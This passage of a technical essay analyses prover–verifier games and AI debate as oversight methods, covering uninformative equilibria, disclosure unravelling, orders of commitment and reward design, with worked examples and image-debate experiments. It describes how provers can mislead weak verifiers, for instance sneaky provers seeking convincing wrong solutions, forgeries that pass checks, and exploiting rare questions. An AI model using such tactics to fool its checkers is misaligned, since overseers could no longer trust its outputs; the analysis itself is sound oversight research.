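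The word "coordination" is slightly misleading here because the prover is worse off under the good protocol, whereas two drivers who settle on the same side of the road both benefit. With the same 99% cap, the prover's average loss rises from 0.69 to 2.31, because the verifier now answers 0 when the bit is 0. The prover takes part only because it treats the verifier's reactions as fixed. Once the verifier relies on the token, the prover can cut its loss from 0.69 to 0.01 when the bit is 1.

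### What would break the proof

When the judge ignores messages, a prover has no reason to prefer one message over another, as long as messages affect its payoff only through the verdict. If the prover earned a small bonus for every valid proof, whatever the verdict, it would send proofs even to a judge that ignored them. The proofs would then carry information, and the judge would do better to respond to them. Someone other than the judge would have to check the proofs. If sending a proof instead reduced the prover's payoff and silence did not, the prover would strictly prefer silence when the judge ignored proofs, and the uninformative equilibrium would be harder to leave.

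The judge must also be able to ignore the messages it receives. Anil and colleagues explicitly allow this by letting the verifier use constant rules, which give the same answer to every input. Limiting what the verifier can see does not prevent this. In their image task, the prover's message determines where the verifier looks, but the verifier can still give the same answer whatever it finds there. A designer could stop the judge from ignoring messages by fixing how it reacts to them, but a fixed judge can be less accurate than one that ignores the debate.

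Finally, babbling requires that every prover have something uninformative to send. If the binary erasure channel had no blanks, the prover would have to send the bit itself and could not babble. In most practical games, a debater can send the equivalent of a blank by being silent, vague or irrelevant.

The proof also assumes that neither side commits to a strategy first. If the judge committed to a rule before the provers chose their strategies, it could do better than it does by ignoring the provers.

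### Verifiable messages need a judge that reacts to them

The token "1" in the binary erasure channel is conclusive proof, but the uninformative equilibrium still exists. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, found the same problem in a model of a sale. A salesman has several pieces of data about a product and earns a commission that rises with the quantity sold. He can be as vague as he likes, but he cannot say anything false. In one Nash equilibrium, he says nothing useful and the buyer ignores whatever he says.

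Milgrom considered this equilibrium unreasonable because no sensible buyer would disregard precise information that he knew to be true. He therefore used *sequential equilibrium*, which, like perfect Bayesian equilibrium, requires a sensible response to every report, even an unexpected one. The buyer's belief must also be consistent with the report. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) includes a similar condition in its definition of equilibrium. After any message, the receiver must rule out every state in which that message would have been unavailable.

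Such definitions do not rule out babbling in cheap talk, because a babbling sender can use every message, leaving none off-path (never sent in equilibrium). With verifiable messages, a prover can send a proof of yes only when the answer is yes, so sending one is informative. In an uninformative equilibrium with conclusive proofs, the proofs that would change the verdict must therefore be off-path, and a rule about off-path messages can exclude the equilibrium.

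### How disclosure unravels

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom each showed, by an argument known as *unravelling*, that a sender who can prove any true claim ends up revealing everything. Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4. The seller knows the quality and can either prove it with a certificate or say nothing. He wants the buyer's estimate to be as high as possible.

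1. If every seller is silent, the buyer's estimate is the average, 2.5. Sellers with quality 3 or 4 can do better by showing their certificates, because the buyer has to believe them.
2. Once they do, silence can come only from quality 1 or 2, and the buyer's estimate after silence falls to 1.5.
3. A seller with quality 2 now does better to show his certificate as well.
4. Only quality 1 is left. The buyer reads silence as 1 and knows the quality in every case.

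Milgrom's proof reaches the result for all cases at once. Let *x* be the salesman's data, *r*(*x*) his report and θ the product's quality. The salesman could always report the data exactly, and the buyer would have to believe him. The report he actually makes must therefore do at least as well:

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta \mid r(x)] \ge \mathbb{E}[\theta \mid x] \quad \text{for every } x.$$

Averaged over all possible data, each side equals the buyer's original estimate of the quality. Since one side is never below the other and their averages are the same, the two sides must be equal. So the buyer learns from the report everything in the data that matters to his purchase. In equilibrium the buyer assumes the worst about anything the salesman withholds, which Milgrom calls extreme skepticism.

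The salesman discloses here because he always wants a higher estimate, the same motive that makes his cheap talk worthless. When the sender does not always want a higher estimate, the result can fail. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) gives the example of a buyer who could prove how much she values a product, but would then face a price that left her no gain. Across the broad class of games it studies, equilibrium outcomes range from full disclosure to none. A persuader in a prover–verifier game does always want a higher estimate, at least if the judge reports a probability. If the judge gives only a yes/no verdict, the persuader can gain nothing from a proof in some cases, such as the earlier example with a 0.7 chance of yes.

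The result also requires the buyer to know that the seller has evidence to withhold. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes a model by Dye (1985) in which the sender may have no evidence, and a sender with evidence can pretend to have none. Suppose half of the sellers above have no certificate. If only those with certificates for 3 or 4 show them, the buyer's estimate after silence is about 2.17. A seller with a certificate for 2 now prefers to stay silent, so the unravelling stops halfway. A prover can likewise pretend to have no proof whenever it might plausibly have failed to find one that exists.

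In the model of *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), full disclosure is an equilibrium despite the costs if and only if the value the sender would reveal is never less than the cost of revealing it. The receiver can sustain this equilibrium by interpreting silence as a value of zero, the most pessimistic interpretation.

A judge's limited attention complicates the result, but disclosure is still useful. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only *k* of a larger number of pieces of data, all of the same kind. In one equilibrium, the salesman shows the *k* most favourable pieces, and the buyer infers that none of the others is better than the worst one shown.

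### Why a trained judge may ignore a proof

Unravelling begins when one sender breaks its silence and the receiver reacts sensibly to the unexpected message. Economists include that reaction in their definition of equilibrium. A judge trained on the messages that provers actually send is not guaranteed to react sensibly to an unexpected one.

The reason is visible in the judge's training loss. If the judge could set its reaction to each combination of input *x* and message *m* separately, the effect of a small change in one reaction would be

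$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v(x,m)} = P(x,m)\;\frac{\partial}{\partial v}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(v,Y)\mid x,m\big],$$

where ℓ is the loss on a single verdict. The factor *P*(*x*, *m*) is the probability that this input and message occur together. If the provers never send a proof, it is zero for every proof, and training leaves the judge's reaction to proofs wherever it started. The provers receive no training signal either, because the verdict does not change with their messages.

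A real network cannot set its response to each message separately, because its weights affect many responses at once. Training on ordinary messages therefore also changes how it would respond to a proof, possibly for the worse. Noisy babbling can harm the judge more than silence in this way. For example, suppose a judge computes its log-odds as *a* + *w* · *m*, where *m* is a message written as a list of numbers. If the provers send random noise, any nonzero *w* makes the judge's probability vary at random, which raises its average log loss. Training therefore pushes *w* towards zero, and the judge becomes less responsive to all messages, including proofs. If the provers always send a blank (*m* = 0), training leaves *w* unchanged.

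A judge that starts as a capable language model may already respond sensibly to a proof it has never seen in this game, because of its earlier training. But neither the equilibrium nor the judge's loss in the game guarantees that it will keep responding sensibly to such proofs.

### When distrust is justified

The same difficulty can arise with a judge who is reasonable about the messages it does receive. Suppose the question is the sum of a long list of numbers, and the judge can add only two numbers at a time. An honest debater is supposed to halve the list repeatedly, as in the prime-counting debate, until the dispute is about just two numbers, which the judge can add.

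Before training, however, a debater with the right total is no more likely to make correct claims about the two halves than one with a wrong total. A judge who gives an honest opinion should therefore disregard these claims, along with an untrained opponent's objections. A debater then gains nothing by dividing the list, and gives its opponent more statements to attack. If neither debater learns to build arguments that the judge can check, the judge's distrust remains justified.

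The debater who answers first can also lose much of its incentive to justify its answers if they are nearly always right. The judge can then be accurate nearly every time by accepting those answers without support and discounting the opponent's accusations.

One way to avoid an uninformative equilibrium is to begin with debates short enough for the judge to settle alone. Once the debaters are reliable at that length, the judge can give some weight to claims that go unchallenged in a slightly longer debate, because the debaters could have defended them in a short one. The judge's trust then grows with the debaters' skill. This requires the judge to follow a set policy about unchallenged claims, or at least to learn one in stages.

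Training rarely starts exactly at an uninformative equilibrium. Provers try different messages, and if some are valid proofs, the judge has an incentive to learn to use them. Anil and colleagues' convergence theorem accordingly assumes that the prover starts with a nonzero chance of sending each available message.

How much exploration helps depends on how often it finds a proof. In their image task, a 3 × 3 plus sign can occupy 64 positions in a 10 × 10 image, so a prover that names a position at random will be right about once in 64 attempts. If the only valid proof were a particular string of 30 bits, a random prover would find it about once in a billion attempts, so exploration would produce almost no proofs.

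Pretraining can make useful messages more common. Anil and colleagues first trained the prover to solve the problem itself, so that its early messages were likely to contain features correlated with the right answer. In the image task, 100 steps of this pretraining brought the prover to about 80% accuracy and considerably sped up the later game, but pretraining until the prover stopped improving made the results worse. Updating the verifier several times per prover update also helped stop the verifier from ignoring messages early on. They report that such measures made training faster and more consistent but weren't essential. Pretraining made no difference on the binary erasure channel, probably because that task is so simple.

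Anil and colleagues warn that a verifier may become accurate by detecting the prover's "tell", an accidental difference between its messages for true and false claims. Such a verifier no longer ignores the prover, but it has not learnt to check proofs. The prover has an incentive to remove the tell, because it helps the verifier reject false claims. If the verifier still cannot check proofs once the tell is gone, it will again have no reason to use the prover's messages.

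## Which order of moves excludes uninformative equilibria?

In the previous section's example, debater B did not show a document that proved its case, because the judge sided with A regardless. Suppose the judge instead announces a rule before the debaters decide how to argue, and cannot change it afterwards. If the rule is to side with B whenever B shows the document, B will show it whenever it can. The judge is then right every time, so a judge who moves first has no reason to choose a rule that ignores the debaters.

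"Moving" here means choosing a strategy, not sending a message or an answer. In a prover–verifier game, the prover always sends its message before the verifier answers, but either player can choose its strategy first, and that player may or may not know the question when it chooses.

### The eight orders

Anil and colleagues list eight possible orders. The *instance* is a particular question together with its correct answer.

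| Order | Failure | Is every equilibrium complete and sound? |
|---|---|---|
| Prover and verifier together, then instance | Coordination problem | No |
| Instance, then prover and verifier together | Trivial verifier | No |
| Verifier, prover, instance | None | Yes |
| Verifier, instance, prover | None | Yes |
| Instance, verifier, prover | Trivial verifier | No |
| Prover, verifier, instance | Flood-the-zone | No |
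| Prover, instance, verifier | Trivial verifier | No |
| Instance, prover, verifier | Trivial verifier | No |

The previous section described the coordination problem, in which neither side can adopt a method of proof alone.

In the four orders with a *trivial verifier*, the verifier chooses its strategy after the instance appears. It can adopt the rule "always say yes" when the answer is yes and "always say no" when the answer is no, which gives zero loss on that instance while ignoring the message. This is like training a new verifier for each question on that question's label alone. Such a verifier would always be right in training but would learn nothing about checking proofs.

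Anil and colleagues also claim that in these four orders a complete and sound protocol need not be an equilibrium. Their argument does not establish this, and the claim appears to be wrong. A verifier with such a protocol has zero loss, and the prover can't do better by sending a different message. When the prover moves first, the verifier reaches the right answer whatever the prover chose, so the prover gains nothing by choosing differently.

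In the two orders without a failure, the verifier chooses first, before it sees the instance. The prover then picks a policy for all questions in one order, and a message for a single question it has already read in the other. Anil and colleagues use both orders to test a trained verifier. They freeze it, then either keep training the prover or search directly for the most persuasive message on each question.

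### Why a verifier that commits first does not ignore the prover

Anil and colleagues' Theorem 2 covers those two orders. It assumes that the input determines the answer and that the verifier has at least one complete and sound rule, *v*\*, available.

1. Suppose the verifier commits to *v*\*. When the answer is yes, some message makes *v*\* say yes, and the prover sends it because it wants a yes. When the answer is no, no message makes *v*\* say yes. The verifier is right on every question, so its loss is zero.
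2. Log loss is never negative. Since the verifier could have had zero, it will not settle for more, and its loss is zero in every equilibrium in which it leads.
3. Suppose the verifier has instead committed to an incomplete rule. On some question with the answer yes, no message makes it certain of yes, so its loss is above zero.
4. Suppose the rule is unsound. On some question with the answer no, some message makes the verifier give yes a positive probability. The prover looks for the most effective message of this kind, so the verifier's loss is again above zero.

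So only a complete and sound rule can be part of an equilibrium. A verifier that ignores messages fails at step 3 or step 4, unless it can work out every answer alone.

Because a complete and sound protocol is also a Nash equilibrium, the verifier gains nothing by changing its rule after reading the prover's messages. Commitment leads the two players to this equilibrium, and once there they would stay even if the verifier were not committed.

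Commitment also gives a persuader a reason to supply proof, which it may otherwise lack. In the example with a 0.7 chance of yes and a bare yes/no verdict, the prover could win by staying silent. If the verifier commits to saying no unless it gets a proof, the prover has to supply one whenever it can. If every true claim has a proof, accuracy rises from 70% to 100%.

A verifier that commits first is in effect a fixed judge, chosen to account for the prover's reply. The limits on fixed judges therefore still apply, and the verifier gets no information if a persuader can send the same messages, with the same effect, whatever the truth. The theorem avoids this problem only because it assumes that *v*\* exists, which means that some messages can prove something to this verifier.

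### When the prover commits first

When the order is prover, verifier, instance, the prover chooses its policy knowing that the verifier will adapt to it. Anil and colleagues call the resulting failure *flood-the-zone*, after the media strategy of spreading so much disinformation that people cannot tell what is true.

In the binary erasure channel, the prover's average loss is 0.69 if it always sends a blank and 2.31 if it always sends the true bit to a verifier whose confidence is capped at 99%. Without the cap, the second loss would be infinite. A prover that moves first commits to the blank because its loss is lower. That comparison plays no part in the prover's choice when it moves at the same time as the verifier.

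Proving the bit only some of the time does not help the prover either. Suppose it proves that the bit is 1 in half of the cases where it could, and otherwise sends a blank. A blank now comes from a 0 twice as often as from a 1, so the verifier's probability of 1 after a blank falls to one third. The prover's average loss rises to 0.83, because the lower probability after a blank adds more to the loss than the proofs remove.

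### How the shape of the prover's payoff matters

The general argument comes from the theory of Bayesian persuasion, which Kamenica and Gentzkow set out in 2011. Let π be the verifier's initial probability of yes and *q* its probability after the prover's message. Let *u*(*q*) be the prover's payoff. Whatever policy the prover commits to, Bayes' rule requires that

$$\mathbb{E}[q] = \pi.$$

The prover can spread the verifier's beliefs out but can't move their average. Its problem is therefore to choose the spread that makes the average of *u*(*q*) as large as possible, within the limits of the messages it has. If *u* is concave, meaning that it rises ever more slowly, Jensen's inequality gives

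$$\mathbb{E}[u(q)] \le u(\pi),$$

and the right-hand side is what the prover gets by saying nothing. With a strictly concave payoff, silence beats every policy that reveals anything about the answer.

Log loss corresponds to the payoff ln *q*, which is strictly concave in *q*, the verifier's probability of yes. Raising *q* from 0.5 to 0.99 increases the prover's payoff by 0.68, while lowering *q* from 0.5 to 0.01 reduces the payoff by 3.91. Anil and colleagues suggest that other convex losses could replace log loss, but any loss strictly convex in *q* creates the same incentive to stay silent.

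The table compares four payoffs when the chance of yes is 0.3.

| Prover's payoff | From silence | From full disclosure | Best policy for a prover that leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln *q*, with confidence capped at 99% | −1.20 | −3.23 | Silence |
| *q* | 0.30 | 0.30 | Any |
| 1 if *q* is at least 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.30 | Partial disclosure, which pays 0.60 |
| *q*² | 0.09 | 0.30 | Full disclosure |

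A linear payoff leaves the prover indifferent between full disclosure and silence. Both are then equilibria, so a linear payoff permits informative play but does not exclude babbling. A convex payoff such as *q*² makes the prover prefer to reveal everything, even though it is still rewarded for a yes regardless of the truth.

The third row describes a verifier that accepts a claim when it is at least as likely true as false. The prover's best policy is to send a blank whenever the claim is true and, when the claim is false, to admit this in four cases out of seven and send a blank in the other three. The admissions reduce the number of blanks sent for false claims, so that half of all blanks come from true claims. The verifier therefore accepts after a blank, and the prover wins 60% of the time.

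These messages reduce the verifier's uncertainty by 0.28 bits, but its verdicts are no more accurate than they would be without the messages. It accepts 60% of claims, about half of them correctly, and correctly rejects the other 40%, so it is right 70% of the time. Rejecting every claim would also be right 70% of the time. The prover has disclosed just enough to change the verdict without improving its accuracy, so this is still an uninformative equilibrium.

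A stricter verifier gets more information from the same prover. If it accepts only when the claim is at least 90% likely to be true, the prover has to admit most of its false claims, and accuracy rises to 97%, while the blind baseline stays at 70%.

This policy works only if the prover commits to it. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) cites a result by Kamenica and Lin on cheap talk with finitely many states and actions. In nearly all such games, a sender can do as well without commitment as with it if and only if at least one of its best outcomes under commitment is deterministic, meaning that each state always leads to the same action. Here a false claim is sometimes accepted and sometimes rejected. A prover free to revise its policy would stop admitting false claims, and the verifier would then stop accepting blanks.

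A prover can sometimes move first without harm. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, the prover, Alice, commits to a strategy before her opponent, the estimator Bob, responds. Bob is a debater, not the judge, and the judge's rule is already fixed, so Alice cannot gain by keeping the judge from learning how to respond to her. Alice moves first to limit the computation Bob needs. If she always gives correct answers, she wins against any Bob, however much computing power he has. To catch a dishonest Alice, the proof constructs a Bob who needs little more computation than she does, by repeatedly playing Alice against herself. This construction works only once her strategy is fixed.

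### Provers that write solutions

The original theorem concerns a prover that always argues for yes. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) adapts it to provers that write solutions to problems. The verifier gives each solution a score *v* between 0 and 1, and its loss measures how well the scores separate correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover is assigned either a helpful role, in which it should convince the verifier with a correct solution, or a sneaky role, in which it should do so with an incorrect one.

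Let *q* now be 1 if the solution fits the role and 0 if it does not. The prover's reward *r*(*v*, *q*) must satisfy two conditions:

$$r(v_1, 1) > r(v_2, 0) \ \text{ for all } v_1, v_2; \qquad r(v_1, 1) > r(v_2, 1) \ \text{ whenever } v_1 > v_2.$$

A solution that fits the role thus always earns more than one that does not, and among those that fit, a more convincing solution earns more. According to their Theorem 1, when the verifier leads, a set of strategies is an equilibrium if and only if the helpful prover always submits correct solutions that get a score of 1 and the verifier gives every incorrect solution a score of 0.

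The proof is similar to the previous one. The verifier moves first and can achieve zero loss, so its loss must be zero in equilibrium. If some incorrect solution had a score above 0, the sneaky prover would switch to it, and the verifier's loss would no longer be zero.

This last step depends on the first condition on the reward. Suppose instead that the prover earned only the verifier's score, whatever its role, and that the verifier gave correct solutions a score of 1 and one particular incorrect solution a score of 0.6. The sneaky prover would submit a correct solution because that scores higher. The incorrect one would never appear, so the mistake would not lower the verifier's payoff, and an unsound rule could survive in equilibrium. Rewarding the sneaky prover only for incorrect solutions makes it look for this kind of weakness, but someone has to know the correct answers to calculate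 that reward.

Kirchner and colleagues found that their training made solutions easier to check but less accurate than training for correctness alone. They call this loss of accuracy the *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) therefore splits the work between a solver and a translator. The *solver*, which is trained for correctness and then frozen, finds an answer. The *translator* rewrites the solution so that the verifier can check it, and should be *faithful*, meaning that it keeps the solver's answer. A sneaky translator has access to the correct answer but writes an argument for an incorrect one.

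Their theorem adds faithfulness to the list. When the verifier leads, a set of strategies is an equilibrium if and only if the translator is faithful, the verifier accepts its translation whenever the answer is correct, and the verifier rejects every solution with an incorrect answer. The equilibrium no longer implies that the system answers correctly. If the solver is wrong, a faithful translator argues for the wrong answer and the verifier rejects it. A solver that is right on 57% of questions would leave the other 43% without an accepted answer. If the solver is never right, a verifier that rejects everything satisfies the theorem's conditions on the verifier.

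Both proofs assume that the verifier can reach zero loss. Kim and Lee justify this by noting that a perfect classifier of solutions would reach it. This is a strong assumption for a theory about weak verifiers. Both papers count a solution as correct if its final answer is correct, so a perfect classifier could answer a multiple-choice question by testing each option, without a prover's help.

The argument requires only that the verifier can recognise some class of well-argued correct solutions and reject everything else, and that this class contains at least one solution to each question the prover is meant to answer. A helpful prover will submit a solution from this class, and the verifier will reject whatever a sneaky prover submits. This is the same assumption as in the original theorem, that the verifier can use a complete and sound rule.

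### Allowing the verifier to make mistakes

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) objects to the original theorem mainly because it requires a verifier that makes no errors. A verifier that never accepts a false claim can handle only problems in the class NP, whose yes answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. Interactive proofs can handle problems up to PSPACE because they allow several rounds of questions and a small chance of error.

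Let ε_c be the highest probability, over all true claims, that the verifier rejects the claim when the prover argues for it as the protocol intends. Let ε_s be the highest probability, over all false claims, that any prover gets the verifier to accept. Hammond and Adam-Day call a protocol *valid* if

$$\varepsilon_c + \varepsilon_s < 1.$$

Their Proposition 7 states that once errors are possible, some verifier-leading equilibria are not valid protocols and some valid protocols are not verifier-leading equilibria. They support it with a game that has two true claims and two false ones. One of the verifier's rules accepts both true claims with certainty if the prover sends the right message, and accepts a false claim with probability at most 5/8. This rule and one of the prover's strategies form a valid protocol. But the pair is not an equilibrium, because the prover can raise the chance that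 one false claim is accepted from 3/8 to 5/8 by sending a different message. This failure is minor, because the verifier's rule remains valid after the change.

The same game is also supposed to have an equilibrium that is not valid, but the example fails because the prover could do better by sending a different message for one of the true claims. Another example can show that the conclusion is still right. Suppose a verifier has two ways of checking arguments, with error rates that stay the same however well the prover argues. The cautious method accepts every true claim and half of the false ones. The shortcut is right about all ordinary claims and wrong about all unusual ones. Ordinary true claims make up 48% of the total, ordinary false claims 50%, and unusual true and unusual false claims 1% each.

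The cautious method is valid, since its errors add up to 0.5. But a verifier that minimises its average log loss will use the shortcut about 92% of the time. It then accepts an unusual true claim with probability 0.08 and an unusual false one with probability 0.96, so its errors add up to almost 1.9. This verifier is far from babbling, since it judges about 96% of claims correctly. It fails because rare questions barely affect its average loss.

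Hammond and Adam-Day's remedy is to score both players on their worst cases and let them exchange several messages. The losses in this game are in effect

$$\text{verifier: } \varepsilon_c + \varepsilon_s, \qquad \text{prover: } \varepsilon_c - \varepsilon_s,$$

with each error taken at the strategies the two sides actually use. Theorem 8 states that if a valid protocol exists, a pair of strategies is valid if and only if it is an approximate equilibrium with the verifier leading.

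This narrowly excludes babbling. A verifier that cannot tell claims apart and ignores the prover accepts every claim with the same probability *c*. Its error rates are 1 − *c* on true claims and *c* on false claims, which add up to exactly 1.

The theorem depends heavily on how loosely it defines an approximate equilibrium. Hammond and Adam-Day set the tolerance so that anything with a total error below 1 qualifies. If the lowest total error the verifier can guarantee is 0.2, it may be up to 0.8 worse than that and still count as being in equilibrium. The theorem therefore adds little to the definition of validity. A verifier that accepts every true claim with probability 0.51 and every false one with probability 0.50 would qualify, but it would need about 40,000 independent runs on a claim to tell the two cases apart with 98% reliability.

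Worst cases are also hard to train on, because a training set contains only some of the possible questions. Hammond and Adam-Day describe an equivalent game with a third player that looks for the true claim and the false claim on which the verifier does worst. They extend Theorem 8 to two provers that can agree on a plan beforehand but cannot communicate while the verifier questions them. A further theorem covers protocols in which the verifier learns nothing except the answer, but it proves only one direction, that equilibria are valid.

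### When the prover breaks ties against the verifier

A follower may have several equally good replies, and whether uninformative equilibria are excluded could depend on which one it picks. Anil and colleagues' proof relies on the follower picking a helpful reply, while Hammond and Adam-Day define equilibrium so that the verifier must account for the most harmful one.

The distinction matters because log loss can produce a tie. Suppose the verifier commits to *v*\*, which assigns probability 1 to "no" whenever the correct answer is no. The prover's loss on such a question is infinite whatever it sends. If it chooses its policy before seeing the question, every policy therefore has infinite average loss, including never sending a proof. A prover that broke the tie against the verifier would never send a proof, and *v*\* would answer no to every question.

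The verifier can remove the tie by being slightly less certain. If it caps its confidence at 99%, then when the answer is yes, the prover's loss is 0.01 for a proof and 4.61 for a blank, so the prover strictly prefers the proof. The verifier's own loss is 0.01, compared with 0.69 if it ignored the prover, so babbling remains excluded. There may be no exact equilibrium, because the verifier can always do better by raising its confidence closer to 100%, and the tie returns only at 100%.

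The tie does no harm when the prover reads the question before choosing its message, because the prover can then avoid an infinite loss on that question by giving a proof. The tie doesn't arise in Kirchner and colleagues' game or in Kim and Lee's, where all rewards are finite.

### When no complete and sound rule is available

The theorems don't cover a verifier that cannot check every claim, but their main idea still applies. A verifier that moves first chooses the rule with the lowest loss after the prover's best reply, so an uninformative equilibrium can exist only if no rule available to it would beat the blind baseline after that reply.

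Suppose true and false claims are equally common, and 60% of the true ones, but none of the false ones, have a proof that the verifier can check. If the verifier commits to believing proofs and to giving claims without proof a probability of 2/7, the share of them that are true, the prover will send every proof it has. The verifier's average loss then falls from 0.69 to 0.42, and its accuracy rises from 50% to 80%. The rule is sound and, although incomplete, is enough to exclude babbling.

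Imperfect soundness is more dangerous, because the prover will look for the best forgery. Suppose genuine arguments pass the verifier's check 90% of the time and the best forgeries pass 50% of the time. The two error rates add up to 0.6, so the protocol is valid. But if only 30% of claims are true, a verifier that follows the check is correct on 62% of claims, while one that rejects everything is correct on 70%. A valid protocol can therefore fail to make the verdict more accurate than the blind baseline, although a verifier that reports probabilities would still gain from it. For the check to improve a single yes/no verdict here, the best forgeries would have to pass less than about 39% of the time.

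Commitment achieves nothing if forgeries pass as often as genuine arguments. Kirchner and colleagues found that their training broke down with very small verifiers, and they suggest one possible reason is that verification may be fundamentally impossible for a verifier that is too weak.

### When the equilibrium is only approximate

Training rarely reaches an exact equilibrium. Anil and colleagues leave approximate equilibria to future work and warn that a system deployed before it reaches equilibrium might behave unexpectedly.

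Small errors by the prover do limited damage if the verifier's rule gives it a strong enough incentive. In the binary erasure channel, withholding every proof from a verifier that is 99% confident raises the prover's average loss by 2.30. A prover whose average loss is within 0.1 of the best possible must therefore send a proof in at least 95% of the cases where it has one. If the verifier rewarded proofs only slightly, the prover could send none and still be within 0.1 of the best possible loss.

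A small error by the verifier is harder to interpret. An average loss of 0.01 is far below the 0.69 from babbling, so a verifier with that loss is clearly using the messages. But its loss would be about 0.01 even if it were 99% confident of the wrong answer on one question in 500 and certain of the right answer on the rest. A prover that could find or choose such questions could deceive it every time.

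## Which rewards exclude uninformative play or make it pay less?

If a judge ignores every message, a debater rewarded only for the verdict gains nothing by sending an informative one. A developer can avoid this by making the judge commit to a rule first or by changing the debaters' rewards. But small differences in scoring can have large effects, and some rewards that look reasonable leave both debaters indifferent to what they show the judge.

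### When both debaters name the same answer

This problem arose in image experiments posted in August 2026, in which the judge learned during the game. The experiments build on the pixel game of Irving and colleagues. The judge, a small neural network, sees only 4 of the 36 cells of an image. Debater A names one of ten classes, such as the digits 0 to 9, and then A and its opponent B choose which cells to reveal. Only the judge learns. A search finds strong moves for the debaters against the current judge, and the judge then takes a training step towards the true class.

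The experimenters compared three scoring rules. The results below are for handwritten digits, where debater A chose two cells and then debater B chose two. The judge knew which debater had revealed each cell but not which classes the debaters had named. B's payoff is always the negative of A's.

| Rule | When B names a class | A's payoff | Judge's accuracy | Accuracy of A's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
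| Asymmetric | Never | Judge's score for A's class | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| Symmetric | Straight after A | Score for A's class minus score for B's class | 58.4% | 93.8% |
| Last-B | After all four cells are visible | Score for A's class minus score for B's class | 87.8% | 88.1% |

The symmetric rule was meant to stop B from criticising without defending an alternative. But if A names a class that no rival can beat, B's best move is to name the same class. The payoff is then a number minus itself, which is zero whatever the cells show. Neither debater gains from choosing which cells to reveal, so the judge in effect learns from random ones. It was 58.4% accurate, close to the 60.6% of a judge trained and tested on random cells.

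The debaters' choice of cells added nothing, but this is not full babbling, because the rules force them to reveal four real cells. A judge that saw no cells would be right about 10% of the time.

A's answers were still right 93.8% of the time under the symmetric rule. B could have won by naming a rival class if A had chosen one that was easy to beat, and this threat kept A mostly accurate. The information was in the debaters' claims, which this judge couldn't see.

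Under the last-B rule, B names a class after the cells are revealed, so it names the class with the highest score. A's payoff is zero if its own class has the highest score and negative otherwise. A therefore has a reason to reveal cells that support its class, and B has a reason to reveal cells that might raise another class's score above it. The fix is incomplete because A gains nothing from a larger lead. A earns the same when its class scores 40% and the next scores 30% as it would if its class scored 99%.

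The asymmetric rule did even better on these figures. The experimenters prefer last-B because a pure critic never has to defend an answer, which may leave the judge with too little confidence in A's answer. With four alternating turns, accuracy fell to 85.2% under the asymmetric rule and 81.4% under last-B, and they could not clearly explain why.

### When the judge can read the claims

A second group of judges saw the named classes as well as the cells. With two turns, their accuracy on digits was 93.3% under the asymmetric rule, 94.0% under the symmetric rule and 94.1% under last-B. The collapse disappeared because the judges mostly adopted A's claim, which was usually right.

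This trust depended on the claim. If a judge gave every claim the same score, A would have no reason to name the true class. Training on the true label penalises the judge for trusting a false claim that the cells could have exposed, so the judge learns to give such claims lower scores. When the judge can't tell a true claim from a false one, A can still gain by making the false one.

The opponent contributed little here. Under *consultancy*, in which a single agent named a class and chose all four cells, accuracy was 94.4%. The opponent mattered more when the experimenters trained the judge on random cells and then froze it. As the search for persuasive cells grew stronger, the accuracy of the lone agent's answers fell by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points on six sets of images, while accuracy under debate stayed roughly level. But debate was never more than 2.9 points more accurate than an average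 of the frozen judge's outputs over all possible sets of four cells. The opponent seems to have done more to stop A from exploiting the judge's mistakes than to help the judge learn.

The experimenters also tested something close to pure cheap talk by letting the debaters send one bit with no fixed meaning along with each cell. In two-turn debates, the judge's accuracy on one set of clothing images was 71.9% with the bits and 71.7% without them. On a set of colour photographs, it was 45.4% with them and 45.9% without. The debaters used the bits, but A's bits mostly repeated the class it had named, which the judge already knew.

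A third kind of judge failed. The experimenters trained it to rate the probability that A's claim was right, and the debaters tried to raise or lower that rating. A's accuracy fell to chance with ten of the thirteen judges, ending between 9.8% and 10.3%, and reached only 20.4% with the best of the other three. Meanwhile, the judges' training loss fell steadily.

The loss did not reveal the problem because a judge can rate bad claims accurately. A judge that gives ten classes equal probability has an average log loss of 2.30. If A's claims are right one time in ten, a judge that rates every claim as 10% likely has a loss of only 0.33. If A's claims were always wrong, the judge could get a loss of zero by rejecting them all, without anyone learning the right answer. The experimenters therefore recommend training the judge on the quantity the protocol is supposed to produce, here a probability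 for each possible answer.

### Paying debaters for information

Instead of rewarding debaters for winning, a developer could reward them for telling the judge something new. Chen, Niu and colleagues, whose result on competitive debate appeared earlier, define the reward of each debater in their *collaborative debate* as

$$u_i = I\big(Y; m_i \mid X_0, M^{(t-1)}\big),$$

where *Y* is the truth, *mᵢ* is the debater's message, *X*₀ is the debaters' initial reasoning and *M*⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ contains the messages so far. A debater that repeats an earlier point earns nothing.

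If a developer could measure this quantity exactly, an informative message would earn a reward even if the judge ignored it. The proof that babbling is an equilibrium would then fail, as it does with a bonus for every valid proof.

The obvious way to measure the gain in practice is to see how far the message moves the judge's probability *q* of the true answer:

$$r_i = \log q\big(Y \mid X_0, M^{(t-1)}, m_i\big) - \log q\big(Y \mid X_0, M^{(t-1)}\big).$$

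If the judge's probabilities are correct both before and after the message, the average of this reward equals the mutual information above. If the judge ignores messages, the two terms are equal and the reward is zero for every message, so babbling is still an equilibrium.

In the earlier question, where the answer is yes with probability 0.7, an honest sender earns an average reward of 0.61 if the judge believes it completely. It earns 0.13 if the judge raises its probability of yes only to 0.75 after "yes" and lowers it only to 0.6 after "no", and nothing if the judge ignores messages. Both sides earn a higher reward from honest communication than from babbling, but if the judge starts out not reacting to messages at all, neither side can reach honest communication alone.

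A developer could avoid this by measuring the gain with a separate predictor, retrained on new transcripts whenever a debater's policy changes. A debater that stopped babbling would then earn a reward even though the judge still ignored it. But once the predictor has learnt to use the messages, it would be a better judge than the one that ignores them. The method also needs the correct answers to compute the reward.

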